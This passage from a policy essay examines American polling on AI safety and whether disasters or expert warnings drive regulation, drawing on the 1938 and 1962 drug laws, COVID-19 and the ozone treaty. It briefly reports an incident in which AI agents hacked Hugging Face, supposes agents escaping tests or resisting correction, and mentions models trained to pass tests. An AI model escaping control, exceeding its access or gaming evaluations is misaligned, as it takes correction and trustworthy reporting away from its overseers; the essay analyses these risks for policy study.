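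The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and modest in India. In China it was too small to distinguish from chance. Yet Chinese participants agreed more strongly than any others that AI requires regulation, averaging 5.59 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.40 in the United States and 4.77 in India. They also had the strongest preference for rules written by governments. A pollster who asked only whether AI needs regulation would have ranked China first without learning that many Chinese participants were content for the rules to promote innovation.

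Enthusiasm for AI also varies by country. The Stanford HAI collection includes a 2025 survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, in which 59% said AI products have more benefits than drawbacks and 52% said the products make them nervous, so some people said both. North Americans and Europeans were generally less excited and more nervous than people in China and Indonesia. US polls are therefore a poor guide to world opinion, but they matter more for AI safety work because so many of the leading AI companies are American.

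### Where AI ranks among voters' concerns

All of these surveys asked people specifically about AI, which seems much less important to voters when it is compared with other issues. In an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults on 8–12 October 2026, shortly before the congressional elections, 35% named AI among the most important issues for their vote, according to EconoTimes. The economy got 85%, the cost of living 84%, health care 69% and the war with Iran 64%. AI trailed even the war by 29 points, far more than the survey's margin of error of 3.9 points.

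Even 35% probably overstates how much AI matters to voters. The five figures add up to 337%, so the average respondent named more than three of these issues and could name AI without dropping another. Almost the same week, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,403 registered voters to name the country's most important problem in their own words. The most common answers were inflation (22%), presidential leadership (14%) and the economy (12%). AI did not have its own category, although education and the media did, and both rounded to zero. Only 2% of answers fell under "other".

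A few of the survey answers in other categories may reflect worry about AI. Fortune quotes a truck driver in Minnesota whose main concern about AI is that self-driving trucks will take his job. If he had taken part in the YouGov survey, he might well have answered "the economy". Worry about AI could therefore affect elections without being recorded as worry about AI. But this kind of worry would push politicians towards protecting jobs rather than paying researchers to test models.

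Of all aspects of AI, data centres come closest to being an ordinary political issue. In *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*, Kiley, Shepard and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,917 registered voters between 28 September and 4 October and found that 61% disliked elected officials who support building data centres in their area, while 8% liked them. In the Quinnipiac survey, 72% of adults opposed an AI data centre in their own community. The business professor Tamilla Triantoro said that AI faces a "public acceptance test" when it acquires a physical location.

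People who object to a data centre may be worried about electricity bills, noise or land, and a company could satisfy them by building somewhere else. In that case, their anger would do little for AI safety work. The AI Policy Institute's results suggest some connection between opposing data centres and supporting AI safety, since fewer voters wanted to ban local data centres when rules for AI came with them. Those rules included job protections as well as safety requirements, so it is unclear which of them reduced support for a ban.

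Voters who do care about AI have trouble finding a party to vote for. In July 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. The Annenberg Public Policy Center had earlier asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have done a better job than President Trump in eight areas. On AI regulation, 24% said "about the same", more than on any other issue, but 73% of Democrats and only 8% of Republicans thought Harris would have done better. This 65-point gap was the smallest in the survey, but that reflects how divided American politics is more than it reflects agreement on AI.

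Approval ratings on AI can mislead for the same reason. In the poll Fortune describes, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. At about the same time, Kiley and colleagues found that 68% disapproved of his performance as president. Many respondents may simply have given their opinion of Trump. The public was also unhappy with the country in general. In an AP-NORC (2026) survey of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, 73% thought it was heading in the wrong direction.

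The parties differ much less on safety measures. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted the off switch, and 72% of each party wanted mandatory safety tests before release. This agreement helps anyone trying to pass a law, but it may not last. Most people have no firm view of which party is right about AI, so a strong signal from their own party could still divide them.

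### Whom people trust

Most people have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, 45% had no trust in them at all, 29% had not so much, 21% had some and 3% had a lot. Most people therefore probably won't believe a company that says it has tested its own model and found it safe.

Americans do not much trust their government to regulate AI either. In the surveys that Stanford HAI collected, only 31% trusted it to do so responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed. The average was 54%, and Singapore's share was 81%. When an AI Policy Institute poll offered only government or companies as the leader on safety standards, respondents chose government by 62% to 24%, but people who prefer government to companies may still distrust both.

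*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults conducted in March and April 2025. It first asked how important it was for a responsible body to monitor the most capable AI systems and oversee their safety. On a ten-point scale, 48% answered ten and 78% answered six or more. When the survey then asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate such systems, more chose "none of the above" than any other answer.

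The researchers interpret this as declining to answer, and conclude that many people have not yet formed a view. These respondents could equally have decided that no one on the list deserves trust, and the survey results fit either explanation. Among people who did choose a type of organisation, more than half picked a partnership, either between several countries or between government and business.

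People who cared more about monitoring made different choices. Sargent and colleagues estimated how each extra point on the importance scale changed the odds of choosing a given body rather than "none of the above". For a partnership of several countries the coefficient was 0.208. A person who rated monitoring at ten rather than five therefore had odds that were

e^(5 × 0.208) ≈ 2.8

times as high, other things being equal. For the US government the same calculation gives about 1.7, and for private firms about 0.6. So those who most want oversight are the least inclined to leave it to the companies. Their liking for international bodies may not run deep, however, because American participants in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment had no clear preference between national and international rules.

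None of this concerns the people who do AI safety work. The closest question is Gallup's on who should test AI systems before release, which allowed more than one answer. Vigers and Lall report that 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% the companies themselves. This shows that the public likes the idea of outside testers.

The poll does not show that the public trusts existing testers. Its question uses the flattering term "independent experts", but critics of the current evaluators dispute their independence. Respondents might answer differently if they learned that these experts often depend on a company's goodwill for access to its models. The question also doesn't mention money. To find out whether people value the work enough to pay for it, a pollster could name a sum, say where it would come from, and ask whether it should go to safety research or to something else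 the respondent wants, such as a local hospital. To measure trust, the pollster could describe a real testing organisation, including who funds it, and ask how much people would trust its finding that a model was dangerous.

### The views of elites

"Elite" can mean different things in surveys. Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 people who had a high level of education, a high income and a professional or managerial job with 6,446 people who had none of the three. The first group represents successful citizens rather than ministers or chief executives, though they mostly come from this part of the population.

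Both groups preferred safety to innovation, but safety affected the elite group's choices by 8.5 percentage points less, a big difference given that the effect for the whole sample was 12 points. The elite group also had a stronger preference for rules written by governments rather than firms, by a similar margin. In general, support for regulating AI rose with education and income. Well-off professionals thus seem to support state regulation of AI but to care less than others about putting safety first.

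This result is tentative. Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned the comparison in advance and label it exploratory. Differences in nationality between the two groups may also explain part of the gap. The elite group probably contained a large share of Indian and Chinese participants, because 48% of the Indian sample and 35% of the Chinese sample had high incomes by local standards, compared with about 13% in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants in India and China had the weakest preference for safety. Comparing elites with other people within each country would show how much of the gap nationality explains.

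AI experts differ from the public much more sharply. The *AI Index* draws on 2024 surveys of 1,013 experts in the United States who had written papers for AI conferences or presented at them, and of 5,410 ordinary adults. Seventy-three percent of the experts expected AI to have a good effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 23% of the public. The gap was almost as large for the economy (69% against 21%) and medical care (84% against 44%). It nearly disappeared for elections, where 11% of experts and 9% of the public expected good effects.

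The public is more worried about AI than experts are, even though it generally expects slower progress. In forecasts that Stanford HAI also reports, ordinary people agreed with experts about future capabilities in only 9% of cases, and when they disagreed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. Experts may feel better about AI because they know more, or because they are partial to a field that employs them. Either way, their views on safety work can't be inferred from their optimism, since a researcher can be optimistic about jobs and medicine and still want far more testing. The survey of experts also dates from 2024, before the AI agent incidents of 2026, and some experts may have changed their minds since.

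Fortune reports that even some leaders of frontier AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, while President Trump has resisted one because he fears that China would gain an advantage. Most people agree with these executives about speed, though they do not trust them. Trump's main argument, about competition with China, concerns a goal that slightly under half of the public rates as highly important.

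Congressional staff matter because they help decide what a member of Congress spends time on. In a survey of senior staffers for the April 2026 edition of Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 93% put inflation and the cost of living among the three issues that would matter most to voters in November. Only 6% named AI and data centres, with hardly any difference between the parties. The staffers were estimating voters' priorities, not giving their own. State legislators had wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about disaster relief than prevention, but the staffers seem to have been about right, since few people name AI when a pollster asks an open question.

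Voters rarely mention AI, but most favour an AI testing law and could punish a legislator who voted against one if an opponent or an accident brought the vote to their attention. A staffer who knows only that voters rarely mention AI may wrongly conclude that they have no opinion on it, or that voting against such a law would be safe.

Two of the four components of opinion are therefore in place in the United States. Most people believe that AI is dangerous, and most support rules and testing, at least while they have to give up little themselves. The issue is not salient to voters, and congressional staff know this. The public does not trust the companies and has only weak trust in the government. Its trust in the people who do safety work is largely inferred from its liking for "independent experts".

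## The view that disasters change minds

American opinion on AI safety most clearly lacks salience, and many people think only a disaster can change that. In their view, arguments about probability have already persuaded most of the people they can. A politician who spends a year on a testing law annoys rich companies and wins few votes. A disaster with identifiable victims changes these incentives within days, because voters pay attention and opponents of the law have to defend themselves in public. People who hold this view need not welcome a disaster, but they think warnings rarely move enough people beforehand, and they can point to many safety laws that followed deaths.

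*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) calls this view the "tragedy narrative" of regulation. In this narrative, a dramatic event shows what can go wrong in an unregulated market, the public protests, and elected officials respond with rules. Carpenter and Sin note that scholars of regulation now widely accept the link between crises and new laws.

### How a disaster can lead to a law

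In a 1984 book on how governments choose what to work on, the political scientist John Kingdon gave an influential account of why only some alarms lead to laws. He built on an older model of organisations. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains that in this model, problems, solutions, people and occasions for a decision often exist independently and combine in unpredictable ways. Kingdon grouped these elements into three "streams" and argued that major change needs all three to meet.

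In the problem stream, officials come to see a situation as something government should deal with. Statistics and reports on existing programmes can persuade them, but Kingdon thought it often took a crisis as well. The policy stream contains the solutions that specialists have worked out. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that specialists may have to prepare a solution before politicians want one, because attention often moves to another problem before anyone can design a solution from scratch. The politics stream covers which party holds power, what interest groups want, and what politicians believe the public mood to be.

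When the streams meet, a "window of opportunity" opens, and somebody has to use it to push a particular proposal. Cairney and Zahariadis point out that most windows close before anyone does. An AI disaster would therefore most help measures that were ready beforehand. A legislature could quickly adopt a tested scheme for reporting incidents, but not the two most demanding levels of audit that Brundage and colleagues describe, because nobody yet knows how to carry them out.

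Kingdon's idea of a focusing event was loose enough to include a powerful symbol or a politician's personal experience. Thomas Birkland, who studied the politics of disasters, argued that this was too broad. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, a paper that Birkland co-wrote, set out his narrower definition. The event has to

- be sudden and fairly rare;
- cause harm, or reveal the possibility of greater harm in future;
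- concentrate that harm on a particular place or community;
- become known to officials and the public at almost the same time.

Birkland speaks of "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will get. His condition that everyone learns of the event at once matters for AI, because a company that discovers misbehaviour by its own AI agent may have weeks to prepare a reassuring account before others find out. An airline has no time to do this if everyone learns of a plane crash immediately.

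Even when an event meets all the conditions, groups still compete over whether it leads to new policy. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most focusing events change which issues dominate a field, and that interest groups then often try to widen or contain the issue. The Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings in the United States also get enormous attention, but DeLeo and colleagues observe that the shootings seldom lead to new policy, because each side pushes its own account of the problem.

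Attention also fades. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described this as a five-stage cycle. First, experts know about a problem that the public ignores. Then a crisis brings alarm and enthusiasm for solving it. Next, people realise what a solution would cost, and then their interest declines. Finally, the issue enters what Downs, as Cahn quotes him, called "a twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest".

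Downs's cycle allows for lasting change if governments create institutions while the public is still paying attention. Peters and Hogwood tested the cycle in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) and found that organisational activity in government peaked at the height of public concern or immediately afterwards. An agency set up then can keep working on the problem after the public has lost interest, as happened in US drug regulation.

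### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the law of 1938

By the 1930s, the 1906 US food and drug law was widely seen as obsolete, but the bill to replace it stalled in Congress for five years. It still did not pass after supporters put on an exhibition of harmful but legal products, which a reporter nicknamed "The American Chamber of Horrors", according to the Food and Drug Administration's history *1938 Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act*.

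According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), doctors had for some time safely treated streptococcal infections with sulfanilamide tablets and powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the South wanted the drug as a liquid. The company's chief chemist found that it would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but did not test its toxicity, which the law did not require. The company sent out 633 shipments, and in September and October the mixture killed more than 100 people in 15 states, many of them children with sore throats.

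Nearly all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists searched for the rest. They and their helpers recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons, so those six had caused all the deaths. The FDA could seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal power to seize it.

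President Franklin Roosevelt signed the new law on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the first reports of deaths. Because of the elixir, Congress had added a section requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. Wax writes in *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* that this changed the FDA from a policing agency that mainly confiscated adulterated drugs into one that increasingly oversaw the evaluation of new drugs.

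All three of Kingdon's streams are easy to see here. In 1937 the FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, pointed out that another drug, dinitrophenol, had already caused many deaths and cases of blindness and was still causing them. This harm had accumulated over several years without getting the bill passed. The elixir, a single company's product, killed all its victims within about two months, while newspapers and radio stations carried warnings. Birkland's definition would lead us to expect this difference. But Ballentine also notes that Congress had settled most of its arguments about the bill by 1937. The law might well have passed a year or two later anyway, though perhaps without the section on new drugs.

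### Thalidomide and Frances Kelsey

Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist, joined the FDA in August 1960. A month later her supervisors gave her an application from the drug company Merrell to sell thalidomide, a sleeping pill already popular in Europe. In an oral history for the FDA, she recalled that they chose her because she was new and they expected an application for a sleeping pill to be easy to review.

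Under the 1938 law, a company could put a drug on sale after sixty days unless the FDA objected. A reviewer could prevent this by declaring the application incomplete, but had to give specific reasons. Kelsey and two colleagues, a chemist and a pharmacologist, found many. The chemist, who had trained in Germany, noticed errors in Merrell's translations from German. The pharmacologist questioned how well the body absorbed the drug. Kelsey thought that many of the doctors' reports were testimonials rather than scientific studies. Merrell sent more material, and the reviewers again found it inadequate.

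In early 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about patients who had developed painful nerve damage after taking thalidomide for a long time. She reasoned that if the drug could harm an adult in a few months, it might also harm a fetus exposed for up to nine. She asked for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy, but Merrell had only a study of women in late pregnancy. The company offered to put a warning on the label. It also kept calling her, and said it wanted the drug on sale before Christmas, the best season for sedatives.

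On 30 November 1961 Merrell told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link with birth defects. Kelsey admitted she was very surprised. She had insisted that Merrell show the drug to be safe, which it could not do, but she had not predicted missing arms and legs.

Very few Americans heard about any of this for another eight months. Helen Taussig, a well-known children's heart specialist, brought photographs of the children back from Germany and showed her findings to doctors and to a House committee considering stronger drug laws. The FDA discovered that Merrell had given thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors, rather than the thirty or forty on its list of investigators. Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* puts the totals at more than 2.5 million tablets and about 20,000 patients. Many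 of those patients did not know the drug was experimental.

Congress already had a bill, and Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings for more than two years, at first mainly about the price and marketing of drugs. In FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, the agency's historian John Swann describes opposition from the industry, the American Medical Association and members of Kefauver's own party, and reluctance in the White House. Kefauver later said the bill was losing momentum, and in July 1962 he alerted the press to thalidomide.

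On 15 July the *Washington Post* ran Morton Mintz's story on its front page, with a headline calling Kelsey a "heroine". *Morton Mintz, NF ’64* reproduces the story's opening, which credits her "skepticism and stubbornness" with preventing the birth of hundreds or thousands of children without arms and legs, and says people had insinuated that she was a nitpicker. Other newspapers quickly picked up the story. In August President Kennedy gave her the highest award for civilian federal employees. The government had already announced that year's winners, and Kelsey recalled that Kefauver's group had put her name forward two or three weeks before the ceremony. In October Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. By her account, years of fighting over drug law "suddenly melted away" and the vote was unanimous.

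The new law required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and required doctors to get patients' consent before giving them an unapproved drug. Regulations issued in 1963 also required companies to send the FDA their evidence of safety before they began testing a drug on people. Kelsey became head of the branch that reviewed these submissions. Her twelve or thirteen physicians started with two or three hundred of them, and the workload soon proved too large. Prestige and legal authority came within months of the newspaper story, but the staff needed to exercise that authority took longer to arrive.

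### Why people could see what Kelsey had prevented

Preventive work usually leaves no visible evidence of the harm it averted, but thalidomide's harm was visible in other countries. The drug injured more than 10,000 children in 46 countries, by the estimate in an FDA history, while the FDA traced about 17 cases in the United States. In roughly half of those, the mother had obtained the drug abroad. Americans could see what the same pill, taken for the same reasons, had done in countries that allowed its sale, so they did not have to trust the FDA's opinion of its own work. By contrast, the Y2K repair teams could point to little more than the absence of major failures at New Year.

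The comparison worked only once people knew which countries had sold the drug. A German doctor named Weicker, who suspected thalidomide early on, wrote to American medical centres to ask whether they had seen more of these deformities. Only one had, in Cincinnati, where Merrell was based. But a letter from the German manufacturer gave him the impression that thalidomide was on sale in the United States, so he concluded that it could not be the cause, since otherwise there would have been cases all over the country. While he believed this, he took the scarcity of American cases, which was due to Kelsey's success in keeping the drug off the market, as evidence that the drug was safe.

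AI safety workers will rarely have such a clear comparison. Companies often release a model in many countries at once, and a loss of control could spread across borders, so there might be no unaffected country to compare with. A comparison like the thalidomide one would still be possible if one company held back a model because of a particular fault and a competitor released one with the same fault. For people to believe the first company afterwards, it would need to have recorded its reasons at the time, as Kelsey did in her letters to Merrell.

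### Pandemic preparedness after COVID-19

The response to COVID-19 is evidence against the idea that bigger disasters bring bigger reforms. The disease had killed more than 2.3 million people worldwide by early 2021. Congress passed eleven laws in response between March and August 2020, beginning with $8.3 billion in emergency money for federal agencies and soon including a $2 trillion relief package. DeLeo and colleagues found that these laws dealt with the current crisis, through measures such as testing, sick pay and loans to businesses, and that none of them changed existing policies or institutions to prevent the next pandemic.

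That was an early verdict, but later budgets mostly support it. In September 2021 the White House proposed spending $65.3 billion over seven to ten years to prepare for future pandemics, but Congress never provided close to that much for the plan. In 2025 President Trump tried to cut tens of billions of dollars from health agencies, including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Congress refused. *The President's 2027 Budget wants to destroy the CDC again* (Faust, 2026) reports that the administration again requested massive cuts for 2027 and that Congress was set to refuse again.

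Abramsky (2026) reports in *Experts Sound the Alarm* that states and localities have lost about $11.4 billion in pandemic response money since the start of 2025. Some of that was probably emergency money that would have run out anyway, so the figure may overstate the permanent loss. But in its September 2026 funding report, the nonprofit Trust for America's Health blamed "chronic underinvestment", as well as recent disruptions, for weakening the public health system. Six years after the pandemic began, then, supporters of preparedness were mostly trying to keep what they had.

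DeLeo and colleagues point out that COVID-19 was harmful and rare but met few of Birkland's other conditions. It arrived over weeks, it affected the whole world rather than one community, and officials knew about it before the public did. This helps explain why it differed from the elixir case, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the pandemic got far more attention than most sudden disasters do.

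The type of reform probably matters too. The drug laws stay in force until Congress repeals them, and they made companies pay for most of the testing. Preparedness needs public money, which Congress has to approve repeatedly, including in years when few people are thinking about pandemics. If AI follows the same pattern, a disaster would be more likely to lead to a requirement to test models than to a well-funded public institute that checks the tests. Two drug laws and one pandemic are thin evidence for a general rule, but the difference fits the research on voters, who give little credit for spending on prevention.

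### What happens after most disasters

Anyone who studies the origins of famous laws will find that many followed disasters. This would be true even if only one disaster in fifty led to a law, because histories of legislation leave out the other forty-nine. A fair test has to start with a list of disasters and count how many led to laws.

Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, did this for 85 countries. Governments had scored their own progress on 22 activities for reducing disaster risk, such as early warning, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers calculated

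policy change = average score in 2011–2015 − average score in 2007–2011,

and compared it with

severity = a country's losses in 2007–2011 ÷ its own long-term average.

They did the same for the number of disasters. Countries with a severity above 1 did not improve more than the rest, although they should have if disasters drive reform. The relationship between severity and improvement was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative, whether the researchers measured deaths, people affected, economic losses or the number of events. In Australia, storms and floods killed nearly three times as many people as usual, and the country's score did not change. In Canada, they killed less than half as many as usual, and its score rose by 0.05. Among countries with unusually heavy losses, Chile improved by 0.85 points and Japan hardly at all.

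Because the scores are self-reported, they could hide a real effect. A flood may show a government that its warning system is worse than it thought, so an honest official might lower the score even while the government was improving the system. Four years is also a short time in which to see reform, and an unprecedented AI accident could have more effect than familiar disasters such as storms and floods. Still, this is much better evidence about what usually follows a disaster than stories about successful laws. It suggests that advocates who expect an accident to bring reform will usually be disappointed.

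### Disasters and the wrong rules

Some critics think the 1962 law that followed the thalidomide disaster was a mistake. In *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, Hooper and Henderson (2024) observe that thalidomide worked but was unsafe, yet Congress responded by requiring proof that drugs work. They add that the FDA could have rejected thalidomide under the 1938 rules. On their account, Kefauver used the tragedy to pass a bill he already wanted, as advocates do in Kingdon's theory.

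This criticism is right about part of the law. Requiring proof that drugs work would not have stopped thalidomide, and it made new drugs more expensive to develop. But the old rules had not stopped Merrell from handing out millions of tablets as "trials", and the new rules on trials and consent were aimed at that practice. Safety and effectiveness are also not entirely separate, because a reviewer who does not know how much good a drug does cannot judge whether a risk of nerve damage is worth taking. Kelsey's first complaint was that Merrell's claims for its drug went beyond the evidence.

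*Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise*, a 2026 paper, makes a more technical objection. It calls the laws of 1938 and 1962 examples of "crisis-driven regulatory panic" that made animal testing the standard, although thalidomide doesn't cause birth defects in rats and mice, the most common laboratory animals. It does cause them in some other species, including rabbits, so the lesson may be that regulators need to require tests on the right animals. Legislators who pass an AI law in a hurry could make a similar mistake by requiring every company to run whichever test would have caught the last accident. Companies could then train their models to pass that test.

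Kefauver did not get everything he wanted either. According to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, Congress removed most of the provisions meant to increase price competition. The thalidomide story had made safety the issue, but it gave nobody a reason to vote for cheaper medicines. Supporters of AI safety work who want research money could have the same problem if a disaster seemed to call for something else, such as longer prison sentences for hackers.

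### When the first disaster is too late

Learning from disasters assumes that society survives them and keeps the power to act. The FDA could send inspectors to collect bottles of elixir, and Merrell's pills could be collected too. People who worry about loss of control fear an accident after which no such recall would be possible, because the AI system would resist correction or too much damage would already have occurred.

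How much this matters depends on how many smaller accidents come first and how often they lead to adequate reform. Suppose that warning accidents happen at a rate of w per year, that a fraction p of them lead to reforms that would prevent a catastrophe, and that the catastrophe itself happens at a rate of u per year until then. If these rates are constant and the events independent, the chance that reform comes first is

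p × w ÷ (p × w + u).

If warning accidents happen once every ten years on average and catastrophes once every hundred, the chance that reform comes before a catastrophe is 91% when every warning leads to reform, and 67% when only one in five does. The rates are invented, but the calculation shows why evidence on how often ordinary disasters lead to reform matters here. Laws may usually pass after disasters, but if most accidents don't lead to reform, waiting for one is dangerous even when small accidents are ten times as common as catastrophes.

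### Whether near misses are enough

Defenders of the view can reply that society does not need to suffer the full disaster to change its mind. Birkland's definition includes events that only reveal the possibility of harm. The 1962 amendments are a good example of a response to such an event, since thalidomide was largely a near miss for the United States.

Bird flu provides some statistical evidence. DeLeo and colleagues counted how often new diseases came up in the *Congressional Record*, which reports the speeches in Congress, in each quarter from 1995 to 2020. They related the counts to the number of human cases worldwide with a model of the form

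expected entries = exp(3.24 + 0.71 × COVID-19 + 0.32 × bird flu + …),

in which the cases of each disease are measured in standard deviations. For bird flu a standard deviation was only about eight cases, and since e^0.32 ≈ 1.37, eight more cases went with about 37% more entries. For COVID-19 it took about 1.7 million more cases to double the entries. (The paper reads the coefficients directly as percentages, which gives 32% and 70%.)

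The outbreak of bird flu that began in Southeast Asia in 2003 never infected more than 120 people a year, yet earlier research that DeLeo and colleagues cite found that it led to fairly robust policy change in Congress. So few infections abroad can hardly have alarmed Congress by themselves. More likely, members were responding to experts who explained what would happen if the virus began to pass easily between people. If so, bird flu is weaker evidence that disasters change minds, because expert warnings prompted much of the response.

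Thalidomide's political effect also depended on people who interpreted the facts. The pill had left the German market in November 1961, and Taussig had described the injuries to a congressional committee, but the deadlock ended only after Kefauver and Mintz turned the facts into a story about a narrow escape. This matches the experiments by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, in which people took more precautions if they saw a near miss as a disaster that almost happened. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant also had large effects, though it caused little visible injury.

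Thalidomide and bird flu, however, had victims abroad, and doctors could show what the same drug or virus had done to them. If an AI agent escapes from a test and someone stops it in time, there may be no victims anywhere. The public then has to rely on an explanation of what the agent could have done next, and the company that built it may hold most of the records.

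## The view that experts and insiders lead

Outsiders who cannot see an AI company's records depend on people who have seen them. Some therefore conclude that experts and insiders will do more than accidents to make society value AI safety work. A senator who cannot read a model's logs can still ask why someone who has read them would give up a well-paid job to raise the alarm. Such warnings will work only if outsiders can tell sincere warnings from self-serving ones, and if the experts they come to trust can get governments to act.

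### Why a sacrifice is persuasive

The economist Michael Spence gave the standard account of costly signals in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). An employer cannot see how able an applicant is, but a degree can reveal it if less able people find a degree harder to get. More generally, a signal separates sincere people from pretenders when

gain to a pretender < cost of the signal < gain to a sincere person.

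A researcher might tell the public that her employer's models are dangerous whether or not she believes it. If she does not, the attention might be worth $200,000 to her in speaking fees and job offers. If she does, she might be willing to give up $1.5 million to speak freely. If resigning means losing $1 million in shares, an insincere researcher would end up $800,000 worse off and so stays, while a sincere one leaves. If resigning meant losing only $50,000, both would leave, and outsiders could not tell from a resignation whether the researcher was sincere. Outsiders also learn nothing from a signature on an open letter if the signatory loses nothing by signing and it makes her look responsible.

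Real people have mixed motives, so in practice a signal only changes the odds. The rates in this table are invented:

| What the researcher does | Share of alarmed staff who do it | Share of other staff who do it | Ratio | Chance that she is alarmed, if outsiders began at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs a letter | 60% | 30% | 2 | 33% |
| Resigns and loses her shares | 2% | 0.1% | 20 | 83% |

Even when a researcher gives up a great deal to resign, her resignation shows only that she believes what she says, and she may still be wrong. It also reveals little about her colleagues' views, since one such resignation might well happen at a company where only a few dozen of thousands of employees were alarmed. Letters are better evidence of how widely a worry is shared, because they can combine weak signals from a thousand different people.

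### The ozone layer

The best precedent for experts leading a change in policy is the protection of the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In the early 1970s, companies were selling large quantities of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for use in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. The chemicals were popular because they were stable and did not burn or poison anyone. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland argued in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes* that this stability was a problem. CFCs would drift up unchanged into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would split off chlorine atoms:

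Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction destroys an ozone molecule and the second releases the chlorine atom, which can then destroy another. A single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules this way.

Nobody had yet observed any ozone loss, and manufacturers argued that governments should not act on an unproven theory. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they were harmful, which cost it nothing at the time. Many Americans stopped buying CFC sprays anyway, and the United States banned most of them in 1978. Then progress stalled. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that CFCs would eventually destroy 16.5% of the ozone layer, but by 1984 it had lowered this to 2–4%.

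In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about a third or more since the 1970s. No one had predicted this "ozone hole". In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. Six months later, an international panel of scientists reported that CFCs were the main cause of the loss, and DuPont announced that it would stop making them. Governments agreed in 1990 to phase out CFCs.

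The political scientist Peter Haas, in *Banning Chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), gives much of the credit to what he calls an epistemic community, a network of professionals who agree on what causes a problem, how to test claims about it and what governments should do. In the ozone case, its members worked at NASA, the US Environmental Protection Agency, the State Department, the United Nations Environment Programme and universities. These jobs let some of them help write the American negotiating position, and delegates from other countries heard similar advice from their own experts.

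Governments had signed a framework treaty in Vienna two months before the British paper on the ozone hole appeared. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, maintained in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the hole did not drive the Montreal talks, because scientists could not yet explain it. People who think disasters change minds can still cite this case too, since the hole was sudden, alarming and easy to show on a map. It must have helped with publicity, and governments moved from halving CFCs to eliminating them after scientists had explained it.

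Self-interest is a more serious rival explanation. Cass Sunstein reports in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that American officials expected the protocol to bring the United States benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from avoided skin cancers, at a cost of $21 billion. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, could also expect to sell replacements for them. The experts' advice therefore suited the most powerful country in the negotiations and, eventually, DuPont. But nobody would have known about these benefits without the experts, so Haas's account and Sunstein's are compatible.

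### How AI differs from ozone

AI has no equivalent of the instrument the British team pointed at the sky. Researchers can measure how well a model hacks or how often it misbehaves in a test, but they have no agreed way to turn these results into a level of danger. Ajeya Cotra of METR helped investigate the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) reports that she wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra knows the evidence well, but another expert could look at the same records and say 5%, and no measurement would show which of them was right.

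Governments could at least count computing capacity. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China agree to limit how many gigawatts of data centres they add. This resembles a limit on tonnes of CFCs, but a tonne of CFCs does the same damage whenever it is emitted, while better algorithms let developers build a more capable model from the same number of gigawatts.

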